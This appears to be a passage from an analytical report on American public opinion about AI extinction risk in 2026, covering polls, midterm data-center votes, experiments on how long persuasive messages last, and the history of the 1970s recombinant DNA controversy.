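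Pollsters began surveying the public soon after Coxon's resignation, and most of them wrote their own questions. Public First, a London research company, interviewed 2,064 Americans for Politico on 13–15 September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Public First surveyed five other countries at the same time. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55 and 65 percent in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Americans stood out mainly in the share who answered "almost certainly", which averaged 12 percent across the six countries.

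The most quoted figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. In it, 38 percent of Americans were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", a total of 73 percent. Two weeks later, Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post. Of these, 33 percent saw a "high risk" that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The margin of error was 2 points overall and 2.8 for questions that Ipsos asked only half the sample.

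Other polls from those weeks concern AI more broadly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The match with Quinnipiac's figure is a coincidence, because a person could blame the companies over fraud or job losses without worrying about extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC in which 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast".

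The Reuters/Ipsos poll also asked directly about attention, which polls rarely do. Sixty-nine percent reported following the news about large AI companies' calls to slow down. Some of them may have seen only a headline, but the figure is better evidence of reach than a post's view count. Reuters/Ipsos would have to repeat the question to show how long people kept following the news.

Chapman University carried out its yearly survey of American fears in April, before the summer's events. According to Popular Science, 51.9 percent feared that AI would harm the political process and 49.7 percent that it would harm the economy, both among the ten most common fears. The survey had not included AI before 2026, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

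### Why 73 percent and 33 percent can both be right

The Quinnipiac and ABC/Ipsos results shouldn't be read as a trend, because Quinnipiac asked how people felt about something that might happen, while Ipsos asked how great the risk was. If 33 of 100 people thought extinction was a high risk, another 40 thought it unlikely but were at least somewhat concerned because so much would be lost, and the remaining 27 were not concerned or had no opinion, Quinnipiac would report that 73 percent were concerned and Ipsos would report that 33 percent saw a high risk. On one graph, worry would seem to fall by more than half in the two weeks between the polls, even if nobody had changed their mind.

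The wording also differs in strength. Something can threaten human survival without ending it, and people can agree that it "could potentially" do so even if they think the chance is small. Respondents to the ABC poll also rated extinction alongside other dangers. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that many jobs would disappear, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54 percent that inequality would grow. Someone who has just called hacking a high risk may hesitate to give extinction the same rating.

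The polls agree much better if one compares only the strongest answers.

| Poll | Strongest answers | Share | With milder answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | Almost certain, or a significant risk | 37% | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Very concerned | 38% | 73% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | High risk | 33% | – |

About a third of Americans seem to have taken the danger of extinction very seriously that autumn, and at least another quarter were uneasy about it. ABC's figure differs from the other two by four or five points, which could reflect fading worry or, just as plausibly, different question wording.

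It is harder to say whether the September warnings raised this level. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already described views of AI as souring in March. The share in the Reuters/Ipsos polls who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, a change within sampling error. In June, before the break-ins, 52 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI, according to TechSpot's *52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI*. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described concern as "rising quickly", based on an Economist/YouGov poll of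 18–21 September. Fifty-three percent of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

The repeated questions are mostly about AI in general, so they could have missed a change in worry about extinction alone. Still, the public was uneasy well before Coxon wrote. If worry had been growing for years and rose only a little in September, there is less of an increase to fade afterwards.

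People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about systems escaping control, the risk these warnings describe. Asked to choose, 52 percent of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in its poll of 16–18 September, most people worried that AI might act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about misuse.

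### Support for slowing AI development

Large majorities favor some action on AI, but support varies with the policy proposed. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Such a requirement would be less strict than licensing. In the same poll, 47 percent wanted to slow development down and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Politico poll, 48 percent of Americans preferred a pause and 31 percent preferred continued development.

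Support for a pause has not obviously grown since 2023. YouGov's first April poll found 69 percent support for a six-month pause, and its second found 61 percent with identical wording. A version of the question that left out the technology leaders' fears drew 57 percent, and one that added the critics' arguments drew 60 percent. Politico found lower support, at 48 percent, but it asked people to weigh a pause against the benefits of more powerful models and didn't limit the pause to six months.

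### AI's rank among public problems

The level of worry about AI is a poor guide to its rank among public problems. Gallup's most-important-problem question is the classic measure of salience because people answer in their own words, so AI is measured against everything else on their minds. A monthly figure for AI from that question would be the best way to follow its rank after September.

AI was not among the top issues in Gallup's and Pew's other surveys of national issues. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation as Big Problems Facing the Nation* (Shepard, 2026) reports that economic issues dominated the ranking in Pew's April 2026 survey. In Gallup's October survey, the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran came first, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* (UA.News) reports that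 half of registered voters called the economy extremely important to their vote, half said this of healthcare, and 47 percent said it of the war. Climate change was last of 11 topics, at 29 percent. Gallup named the topics, so these answers can't show how many voters would have brought up AI unprompted.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the survey, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly 25 percent thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two.

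Only about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues, since 27 percent expected extinction and 25 percent did so without prioritizing AI. That is 7 percent of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else who put AI in their top two. Rounding makes such small shares unreliable, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue.

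Jain's title slightly overstates the case in saying that these voters don't care. A voter who can name only two issues has to leave out a third, and someone who expects extinction in fifty years may sensibly vote on this year's rent. Others may think no politician could prevent it. Some may have picked "likely" without believing it in a way that affects what they do. Polls can't easily distinguish these groups, though each would respond quite differently to a new warning. A voter who thinks extinction is far off could change her priorities after a break-in, while one who thinks politicians are helpless might become more frightened and still vote on something else.

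Jain's survey preceded the break-ins, so AI may have moved up since. In the autumn, however, it was still well behind the economy and living costs in an AP-NORC survey cited in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reports that the share of Americans naming inflation as their most important issue reached a record in October, after four years in which inflation had ranked first. Hilgartner and Bosk would expect these economic concerns to keep AI's rank low, however frightening the warnings were.

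### The exit polls of November 2026

On 3 November, AI seemed to matter to most voters. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23 percent called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and 33 percent called them a major factor. The total, 56 percent, is more than nine times the share who had put AI in their top two issues in June.

Most of that difference comes from the questions. A voter can call every issue on a list a major factor, but can name only two top issues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. Majorities of women, Latinos and young voters called the cost of living crucial (CBS News, 2026). In Wisconsin, a pre-election Marquette poll found strong opposition to data centers, yet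 voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy (The Free Press Journal, *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*).

News outlets disagree about what the 56 percent were judging. Nazzaro and Frazin write that the question concerned data centers, while The Free Press Journal reports that voters called "AI and data centers" a factor. The second description suggests that voters were judging AI itself, but the first could mean they were judging a data center near their homes.

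The best evidence on why people oppose data centers is an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Sixty-five percent opposed data centers in their communities. The researchers asked people to explain in their own words, which avoids suggesting reasons to them.

| Reason | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
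| Damage to the environment | 28% |
| Noise and other harm to quality of life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Any worry about catastrophe would fall within the 13 percent who distrusted AI or its makers, and probably accounts for only a fraction of them. One respondent wanted AI to be "proven safe" before mass deployment, which could refer to almost any kind of harm. The interviews took place after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins but before Coxon resigned, so distrust may have been more common by November. Even if distrust had doubled, people would have mentioned it only about as often as the environment.

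Fear of job losses is another likely motive. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI, as well as anger over energy prices and large technology companies. That fear has recently grown. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In Pew's June survey, 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over twenty years, up from 64 percent two years before. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) found that concern about AI had kept rising among younger adults.

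The ABC poll suggests that opposition to data centers is more than local annoyance. In that poll, 72 percent opposed a new data center in their own community, and 66 percent opposed building new ones anywhere in the country. Concerns about noise and local water supplies alone would not explain such wide opposition to data centers elsewhere. National worries about electricity prices or the climate could explain part of it, but so could dislike of AI itself. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them.

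Voters also acted on these views. The Free Press Journal counts 41 local measures to restrict data centers on ballots in ten states, of which voters rejected only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Some trackers had different counts while results were still coming in. In August, opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. But people who had already turned against Trump may have adopted his opponents' view of data centers, so this doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote.

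Nazzaro and Frazin call data centers one of the only tangible representations of AI development, so the buildings could supply the daily reminder that, in Downs's account, keeps people interested. Candidates who win on the issue also have a reason to keep talking about AI, which may give people worried about extinction more chances to be heard. But interest in data centers may not lead to action on the AI warnings, because banning them from a town does not change how developers test their models, and a legislator can satisfy most of the 56 percent by lowering electricity bills.

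As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a national poll about AI with interviews conducted after the election. Even the Talking Points Memo article, which appeared after the vote, relies on the August survey. The latest polling on extinction is the ABC poll, which ended on 13 October, five weeks after Coxon resigned. A fall in concern as slow as the one after April 2023 would hardly show in five weeks. To detect one, YouGov would have to keep asking its original question through 2027, preferably in the same format.

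## Experiments on what sets attention off and how long its effects last

The polls of autumn 2026 can't show whether Coxon's warning made people worried or whether they were growing worried anyway. A randomized experiment can separate the two because it shows a message to people chosen at random, who should otherwise resemble those who don't see it. A few experiments have tested warnings about AI, but they measured only the immediate response. The evidence on how long effects last comes from experiments on election advertising and newspaper opinion pieces.

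### What a warning does when people read it

In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that campaigns for awareness of existential risks, tested the effects of seven news items about AI and extinction. It recruited 350 Americans, 50 for each item, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Participants named three events that might cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause it, and rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10. They then read or watched one item and answered again.

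Average concern rose after every item, by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, with the largest rise after an essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Another Time essay, co-written by the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, had one of the smallest effects.

This design has no control group. Participants who answer a question before and after reading an alarming article can guess which answer the researchers hope for. Others may raise their answer just from spending ten minutes thinking about extinction. If some participants had read an article on another subject between the two rounds, their answers would have shown how much of the increase came from the procedure.

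The Observatory also concluded that items from trusted outlets raise awareness more. After an item from The Economist, 52 percent of participants showed more awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with about 30 percent after items from Fox News, which fewer of them trusted. But with 50 people per item, chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of about 20 points or more. The gap between The Economist and Fox barely reaches that, and the items also differed in length, author and argument.

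The share of participants who named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any news item rose from 6.9 percent in the December 2022 round to 12.3 percent in the April 2023 round. This comparison doesn't have the before-and-after problem. The Observatory calls the change growth of 178 percent, but it is an increase of 78 percent. Between the two rounds, coverage of ChatGPT grew and the pause letter appeared, so the increase can't be attributed to either one.

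Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, also from Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They randomly assigned participants to see five headlines about existential risks, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none. Each headline came with a short lead text. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that style would not differ between the groups.

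The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June, or 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in June, the increase was 0.31 points, about 3 percent of the range, and after a correction for the number of tests it could easily have been due to chance.

In the Observatory's study, concern rose by 7 to 15 percent of the scale. Whole articles and videos may persuade more than headlines do, or the before-and-after design may have exaggerated their effect. Hoes and Gilardi's control group read nothing, so part of the effect they found could come from reading about AI at all, whatever the headlines said.

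### Whether extinction warnings displace concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments mainly to test the critics' claim that extinction warnings distract people from present harms, such as biased decisions and false information. If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should rate present harms lower than people who read nothing. The table gives the difference between the two groups for each question about present harms.

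| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
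| How large would their impact be? | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How large would their impact be? | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had to adjust theirs upward because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect on anything, about three of the 69 unadjusted P values would, on average, fall below 0.05 by chance.

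Six of the seven estimates are positive, so extinction headlines, if anything, made present harms seem slightly worse. The exception is a drop in the May result for impact, which would have supported the critics but narrowly missed the threshold. The June experiment did not reproduce this drop, although it had more participants and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Together, the results are good evidence against a large distraction effect on people's opinions, but they do not rule out a small one.

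In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the result further and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

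Her wording is better, partly because the experiments measured concern, while the critics often complain about attention. A participant can give every danger on a list the top rating, so Hilgartner and Bosk's account of competition for limited space could hold for newspapers and legislatures even if it fails for questionnaire respondents.

Neither the Observatory nor Hoes and Gilardi measured effects days or weeks later. The Observatory says it examined only short-term effects and recommends studies that follow people over time. Hoes and Gilardi describe no second interview, and they excluded participants in each experiment from the later ones.

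### How long a persuasive message keeps working

The best-known measurement of decay comes from the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues persuaded the campaign of the incumbent, Rick Perry, to randomize when and how heavily it advertised. The campaign ran about $2 million of television and radio ads this way in January. The ads started in different weeks in different parts of the state, so the researchers could compare places where they were already running with places where they were not. Interviewers called about 1,000 registered voters a day.

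*The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized experiments, reports that Perry's standing with voters improved by an average of 4.73 percentage points in weeks when the television advertisements aired. The effect in the following week was −0.17 points, which is practically zero. The heaviest advertising added about 6 points while it aired, and radio had no significant effect. Even if a tenth of the television effect had survived for a week, its half-life would have been about two days.

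Gerber and colleagues think this pattern fits priming better than on-line processing. In priming, a message briefly brings certain thoughts to mind and changes people's answers while those thoughts are easy to recall. In on-line processing, people adjust their overall judgment of a candidate as they hear each message and keep the new judgment after forgetting the message. If an AI warning only reminds people of a fear they already have, its effect should disappear as soon as they think about something else, but it could last much longer if the warning changes their judgment of how dangerous AI is.

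Perry's main advertisement gave voters little to judge. It showed landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while he said he was proud of Texas. Voters in state races may also be unusually easy to sway briefly, since advertising effects there tend to start larger and fade faster than in presidential races.

The effects of written arguments seem to last longer. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports two randomized experiments using five opinion pieces, one with members of the public and one with people in elite positions. Reading a piece moved opinion on its subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month.

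The two findings are compatible. A warning such as Amodei's essay is closer to an opinion piece than to a television advertisement, because it gives reasons. But most people who came across the 2026 warnings saw only a headline or part of a post while doing something else, whereas participants in Coppock and colleagues' experiments had agreed to read a whole article. So the month-long effect probably applies to a small part of the audience. The experiments also measured opinion, which can outlast attention.

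Neither experiment included an organized reply to its message, though real warnings draw replies. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how people respond to opposing messages heard in different orders and at different intervals. When people heard both sides at once, the messages largely cancelled out. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people favored the side they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier message had faded. But people who weighed the information carefully as they received it held stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard first.

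This suggests that the timing of the reply matters. People who heard on the same day about Coxon's warning and the charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger may have ended up with roughly the views they started with. If they heard the charge a month later, it may have influenced them more than the warning did. A group that wants a warning to last would then have to keep repeating it, even if the first version was convincing.

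### What news stories do to public discussion

Coverage and public discussion usually rise together, so it is hard to tell whether reporters start discussions or follow them. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) spent nearly five years persuading news outlets to let them randomize the timing of real stories. Thirty-three outlets, most of them small, took part in the main experiments.

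For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, jobs or climate. The journalists chose the subject and wrote the articles as they normally would, but they couldn't use breaking news, because the stories had to be publishable in either of two weeks. King and colleagues then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, randomly chose one for publication, and used the other as the control.

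The stories added 13,166 Twitter posts about the broad policy area over the week, equal to 62.7 percent of a normal day's volume. The figures imply a normal volume of about 21,000 posts a day, or 147,000 a week, so the weekly total rose by about 9 percent. That is a large increase for stories from an average of three mostly small outlets. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and across regions.

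The experiments show that news coverage can start a public discussion even when no dramatic event has just happened. They don't show how long the discussion lasts, because King and colleagues compared single weeks. If outlets published in the first week and people were still discussing the subject in the second, that discussion would count toward the control week and make the stories' effect look smaller than it was.

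The 11 policy areas King and colleagues studied did not include AI, but their result gives some support to the idea that coordinated reporting could keep AI risk in public discussion between incidents. It is uncertain whether a group of outlets could do this every month, because the researchers deliberately avoided using any outlet too often.

### What rival news takes away

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg asked whether television coverage affects the American government's decision to help victims of natural disasters abroad. Worse disasters get both more coverage and more relief, so a simple comparison would mislead. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used the Olympic Games, which take up news time that a disaster might otherwise get but have nothing to do with how much help its victims need.

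The study included 5,212 disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. American network news covered about 10 percent of them, and the US government's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief in 19 percent. Besides the Olympics, the study used a measure called news pressure, the number of minutes that evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, the top three stories averaged 16.5 minutes per half-hour broadcast.

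Two storms in India illustrate the comparison. The first killed 250 people during a quiet news period. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released relief. About a year later, a similar storm killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks did not cover that storm, and the ambassador did not declare a disaster.

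The same pattern appeared across the full set of disasters. According to Duck of Minerva's *The Olympics Make You Care Less About Milwaukee*, a blog post about the study, disasters were 5 percent less likely to receive relief during the Olympics. If this means five percentage points, the drop is about a quarter of the usual 19 percent rate. To have the same chance of relief, a disaster needed six times as many casualties when news pressure was highest as when it was lowest.

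To get from these differences to the effect of coverage itself, Eisensee and Strömberg used a method known as instrumental variables. In its simplest form it divides one difference by another:

effect of coverage = (change in relief during the Olympics) / (change in coverage during the Olympics).

If, to use invented numbers, the Olympics reduced the chance of coverage by 5 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3, then coverage would raise the chance of relief by 60 percentage points (3 divided by 5). The estimate applies only to disasters whose coverage depends on what else is in the news. A disaster that kills 100,000 people will be on television even during the Olympics. The method also requires that the Games affect relief only through the news. If ambassadors worked less during the Olympics, the estimate would be too high.

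Most AI incidents are probably of the middling sort whose coverage depends on other news. The chance that the networks would cover a disaster at all fell quickly over the first 20 days and then stayed low. If a war or an election crowds out an AI warning during those weeks, the warning may get no coverage until a new event occurs.

However, this study would be hard to repeat for AI. Nobody chooses when an earthquake happens, but a company can choose when to disclose a break-in, and one that wants little coverage will prefer a busy news day. Researchers would have to use a date that the company did not control, such as the date on which an outsider discovered the incident.

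The type of danger also affects coverage. For each person killed by a volcano, 40,000 people had to die in a drought for the networks to be equally likely to cover it. Sudden, visible disasters are much more likely to be covered than slow ones. If the same is true of AI, a gradual loss of human control would get far less coverage than one dramatic break-in, even if the loss of control were more dangerous.

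Disaster relief is also much easier to obtain than a new law. An ambassador could declare a disaster alone, and before 2002 the declaration initially released at most $25,000. A licensing rule for AI developers would need votes from hundreds of legislators, so the study is better evidence that coverage affects officials' quick decisions than that it affects legislation.

### Extinction messages and concrete harms

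People who want to mobilize the public disagree about which dangers to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Their article appeared in November 2025, eight months before the break-ins. They work for organizations that want stronger AI policy, so they are criticizing a strategy their own side uses.

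Their main evidence is a message test run on 20 and 21 October 2025 with 1,063 Americans. It used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

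This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because people can't call all of them persuasive, but it doesn't measure their absolute strength. One of the six themes has to come last, whether all of them would move people to act or none would. The participants also only predicted what they would do. Each theme had three messages, so a single weak one can change the result. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about AI as a therapist. Without it, the theme's average was zero, the midpoint of the scale.

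The test took two days and had no follow-up, so it can't show which messages have lasting effects. For that part of the claim, Trippenbach and colleagues rely on Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out, and were otherwise very low. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, after news of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose then.

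These data show that a concrete tragedy can attract more interest than a statement signed by experts, but not that the interest lasts. Searches about suicide also came in separate bursts, after deaths reported in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, and the series ends about a month after the largest burst. Stories about chatbots and teenagers may fade as fast as stories about extinction. The choice of search term may also matter, since few frightened people would type "AI extinction".

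The rest of the argument is inferred from psychology. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect responses to AI warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated the danger higher after seeing the extinction headlines, so they did not simply reject them. But they considered present harms more likely than existential ones, which supports the claim that people engage more with dangers close to their own lives.

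People report similar levels of concern about AI's effect on jobs and about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues' survey of five countries found 57 percent concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. They also cite polls in which about 60 percent were concerned about losing control of AI. If concern were enough to mobilize people, messages about extinction should work about as well as messages about unemployment. Messages about jobs and children may do better in the message test because people can imagine what they would ask a politician to do about them. In focus groups, though, people who cared deeply about their jobs rarely connected the risk to political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

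Events in the autumn of 2026 contradict the strongest version of the argument, in which Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that "much of the population may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the message of existential risk. Ten months later, Coxon's blunt warning reached a very large audience, and about a third of Americans told pollsters they took the danger very seriously. Lawmakers and campaigners were still working on the issue in early December.

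It is a weaker counterexample to the claim about sustained mobilization. Trippenbach and colleagues expected bold messages to catch attention at first and be dismissed later, so an initial surge fits their theory, and three months is too short to rule out the later dismissal. The warnings also followed real break-ins. Trippenbach and colleagues say *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, succeeded because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. By the same reasoning, extinction warnings should work better once AI has done something alarming that people can picture. The AI-related measures Americans voted on in November were about data centers, which most opponents disliked because of more immediate concerns than extinction.

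To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how many people joined organizations, gave money or called their representatives, and how many kept doing so. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using membership and donation records. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published such records for the autumn.

There is also a dispute about whether mobilizing people over jobs or children would help prevent a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues think it could, because a law passed after a suicide might require safety testing, independent audits and whistleblower protections, which would also apply to catastrophic risks. They compare this to concerns about air quality and biodiversity, which grew together into environmental policy. But they admit that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. Coppock and colleagues' results are another reason for doubt, because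 their opinion pieces had very small and insignificant effects on issues other than the one discussed. Someone persuaded that chatbots endanger children may not become more worried about extinction, so campaigners would have to make that connection explicit.

An experiment could test the claim about duration directly. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about extinction, jobs, or a neutral AI topic, invite them to take a real action, and contact them again after one month and three. The sample would have to be large, because the 0.31-point effect in Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment was only about twice its standard error, the usual size of chance variation in such an estimate. If half the effect remained after a month, detecting it equally clearly would take about four times as many people, some 19,000 instead of 4,800, all of whom would have to return for the second interview.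 Fewer people would be needed if the articles were longer and had stronger initial effects, or if everyone answered the same questions before reading.

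## Case histories of alarm about new technologies

The experiments on AI warnings measured only people's immediate response, but several older alarms about technology have already ended. Four of them concerned genetic engineering, nuclear power, nuclear weapons and the Year 2000 computer bug. Attention to each lasted about two to five years, depending on what one counts, and ended in a different way.

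### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, and they were the first to worry about it. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to object to an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in hamsters. Berg postponed that part of the work. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during most of the controversy, writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that the discussion stayed among scientists for three years. About 100 of them met to discuss tumor viruses in January 1973 and made no effort to invite the press.

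In July 1974, Berg and his colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could assess the hazards. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it.

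The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. About 150 scientists attended, along with 16 journalists who had agreed to publish nothing until it ended. The scientists voted to resume most research under strict rules, with only four or five opposed. An NIH committee adopted their statement as interim rules the next day, and the NIH issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976. These ranked laboratories from P1, which required ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required bacteria so weak that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

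Public attention to recombinant DNA research rose just as the scientists thought they had settled the matter. In June 1976, a Boston weekly ran a cover story about a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build for this research. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, who had been fighting the university for years over parking and buildings, held hearings on the research. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to treat it as a matter of local public health. Massachusetts cities already had broad powers over anything that might make residents sick, so Cambridge could act at once.

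The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers and physicians. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 the board decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council made almost all of the board's recommendations law in February, well after the three months had ended.

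Congress took up the subject that year. Sullivan's *Legislating the Laboratories* describes a Senate bill from Edward Kennedy that would have created an 11-member national commission to license the research and send inspectors. Six of the members had to be people who had never worked in biological research. A milder House bill left the rules to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare. These licensing proposals closely resembled ones that some people now want for AI, and they were moving forward in the summer of 1977, three years after the letter.

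But by then several of the people who had given the warnings were withdrawing them. Roy Curtiss, who had agreed to the moratorium, had bred a strain of *E. coli* that could multiply only in special laboratory conditions. He had come to think work with K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was harmless, and in June 1977 he wrote a letter objecting to how the bills defined recombinant DNA (Curtiss 1977). About 50 researchers at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed unanimously that such experiments could not make K-12 cause an epidemic. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that the call for caution had nearly produced a panic. That summer 277 scientists signed protests against the legislation.

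None of the bills became law, and participants gave different reasons. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper for a House subcommittee, Zimmerman (1978) says that almost everyone agreed on the main point, which was to extend the NIH's safety rules to private companies. He says the bills stalled because they contained so much administrative detail that amendments piled up, and because scientists misunderstood them. Zimmerman was presenting a simpler two-year bill, so he had a reason to blame the drafting. That bill failed too, which suggests that by 1978 excess detail was no longer the main obstacle. Universities also lobbied hard. *Playing to Win*, a Harvard Crimson article, reports that Harvard hired a registered lobbyist and joined "Friends of DNA", though it did want federal rules that would override stricter local ones.

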